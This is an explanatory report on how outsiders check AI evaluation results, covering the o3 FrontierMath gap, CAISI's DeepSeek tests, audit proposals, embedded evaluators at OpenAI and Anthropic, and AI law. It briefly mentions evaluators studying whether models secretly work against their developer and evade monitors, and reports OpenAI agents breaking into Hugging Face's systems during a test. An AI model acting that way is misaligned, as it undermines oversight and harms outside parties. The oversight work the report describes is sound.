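Even with a full record, outsiders can check a result only if they can access the model. To repeat a test, a second team needs the same model version, settings, test items and scoring rule. If its score differs, it usually also needs the original transcripts to find out why. The team must also be free to publish its findings, which a contract with the developer may prevent.

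Outsiders can check a published result in three ways:

| Check | What the outsider needs | What the check can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the test | the same model, settings and questions | mistakes in the original run, lucky scores | flaws in the test itself |
| Inspecting the developer's records | logs, training data, staff who can explain them | unpublished runs, grading errors, test questions in the training data | anything the developer did not record or hand over |
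| Running a new test | the model, and questions its developer has not seen | scores that do not carry over to similar tasks | the reason for the difference |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that do share private information usually set the terms in individual contracts that the public can't see.

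A developer that hands over its model to an outside evaluator risks a rival obtaining it, and the evaluator's private test questions can leak during testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do particularly little to protect evaluators.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The two tests differed in several ways:

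| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | over 25% | about 10% |
| Model | preview version | released version |
| Computing | "aggressive" settings, in OpenAI's words | the released model, with less computing behind it |
| Questions | 180 | 290, from an updated set |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap, because its standard error with these numbers of questions is about 3.7 points. A member of OpenAI's staff explained that the company had adjusted the released model to make it cheaper and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports. The ARC Prize foundation's results support this explanation, since the released o3 also did significantly worse than the preview on the foundation's reasoning tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

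Epoch AI's result therefore shows that OpenAI's figure was a poor guide to the model people could use, but does not prove that the figure was false. A customer who relied on the December score would probably have chosen o3 for hard mathematics, although the smaller o4-mini did better in Epoch's test. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, puts o4-mini's score at 15% to 19%. Nobody could check OpenAI's figure by repeating its run, because the company did not release the preview version.

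Epoch AI ran the test itself, but it was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set private so that it could still test models independently. It also admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

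### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Outsiders can check an open model without the developer's help. CAISI (2026), the NIST centre that tests AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips in April 2026 with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. It then ran nine benchmarks that it had chosen before seeing the results.

By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 show where the difference came from:

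| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | software | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% |
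| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek's model matched or beat Opus in science and mathematics and trailed in the other three subjects. CAISI combined the results into a single score with a statistical model like the one Keller and colleagues recommend, and weighted the five subjects equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, with 95% intervals of just under 30 points either way. A 200-point gap means the odds of solving a task are about three times as high, so Opus would succeed about 75% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

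The largest gaps are on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not fully public. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, the model may have learned from public questions, or the model may be weaker at these kinds of task. CAISI's results can't show which of these explanations is correct.

The "eight months" also depends on CAISI's choices. The gap would shrink if mathematics had more weight. CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks. It used one simple scaffold for all models and limited the agent tests to 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such settings. CAISI is a US agency comparing American models with a Chinese one, and outsiders can't re-run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. But it committed to its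 benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

### Government tests with shared or secret questions

When several teams run the same test, they can find out how much their methods affect the result. The International Network's institutes did this with agents in 2025. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. It warns that evaluators can miss risks if they check only an agent's final answer and not the steps that led to it. The network will focus particularly on agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI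 measurement* (2026).

NIST's blind-data programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), keeps its test questions secret, so only NIST can repeat a test exactly. Researchers can contribute new datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can also submit models and see how they compare with others under the same scoring rules.

AITE will not soon provide independent checks of the safety claims in system cards. The three initial tasks in the NIST announcement all involve analysing images. They cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS, and language tasks will come later. The first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST says that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product.

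### Proposals for audits

Finding out that a developer ran 27 versions and published the best requires access to the company's records, because re-running the benchmark would not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits in which independent experts use private information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because such models can cause harm before any public release.

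The proposal has four assurance levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. Current practice reaches this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

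Two of the proposals directly concern reproducibility. The first is that auditors should choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and should make their procedures reproducible where they can. The second is that auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding should expire when those conditions change. An audit of a model's refusals, for example, would expire when the company replaced the model.

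Critics could object that many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would do the audits. The paper partly addresses this by calling for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Embedded evaluators

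In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord under which they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter saying that evaluators should, at minimum, control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

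On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | narrower than METR's own proposal |
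| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors get some of the material that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased model versions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than an outsider needs to repeat a benchmark, but less than employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI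 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see valuable secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out its sharpest critics. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organisations credible and their work valuable, but says the programme does not meet the September promise.

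Employees also need to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Anthropic chose Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The researchers argue against such ties in their letter, because an evaluator with other contracts at stake has more to lose from a critical report. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

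Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that leading developers would pay into. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, although the money would still come from the industry. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would take the first steps. Its members are AI developers, so the fund would need rules that keep them from choosing their own evaluators.

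The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom, but Reuters reports that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. It also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use.

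Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers can therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusion themselves.

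Even evaluators with the right to publish may hold back. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that while drafting and editing the report they had considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

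### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. The rules below differ in their legal force and in who gets to see the information:

| Rule | Status at the end of 2026 | Main duty on evaluations or energy | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | binding, has applied since August 2025 | document the model, including its known or estimated energy use | regulators, on request |
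| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3 | voluntary | run valid and reproducible evaluations, usually with independent evaluators as well | the EU's AI Office, sometimes a public summary |
| California's SB 53 | binding, has applied since January 2026 | summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of third parties | the public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | applies from January 2027 | publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | the public for protocols, the state for incidents |

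The EU code comes closest to requiring reproducible evaluations. Its Appendix 3 covers models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Evaluations of these models should have internal validity (the result is sound within the test) and external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test), and they should be reproducible. Signatories also have to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search. They send the results to the AI Office and publish a summary only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore have enough detail to check a result when the public doesn't.

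The AI Act's duty to document energy use is binding but loosely specified. A developer that does not know its model's energy use may estimate it from the computing resources used. Annex XI does not specify whether to count cooling, idle machines or failed training runs, and does not require carbon or water figures. Developers of some open-source models are exempt. The code's documentation form is a little more specific and includes training energy in megawatt-hours. For everyday use, it includes the amount of computation in a benchmark, but not electricity.

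California's law requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much third parties were involved. The law does not require an outside audit, and a summary can comply without stating the temperature, prompts or number of runs. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.
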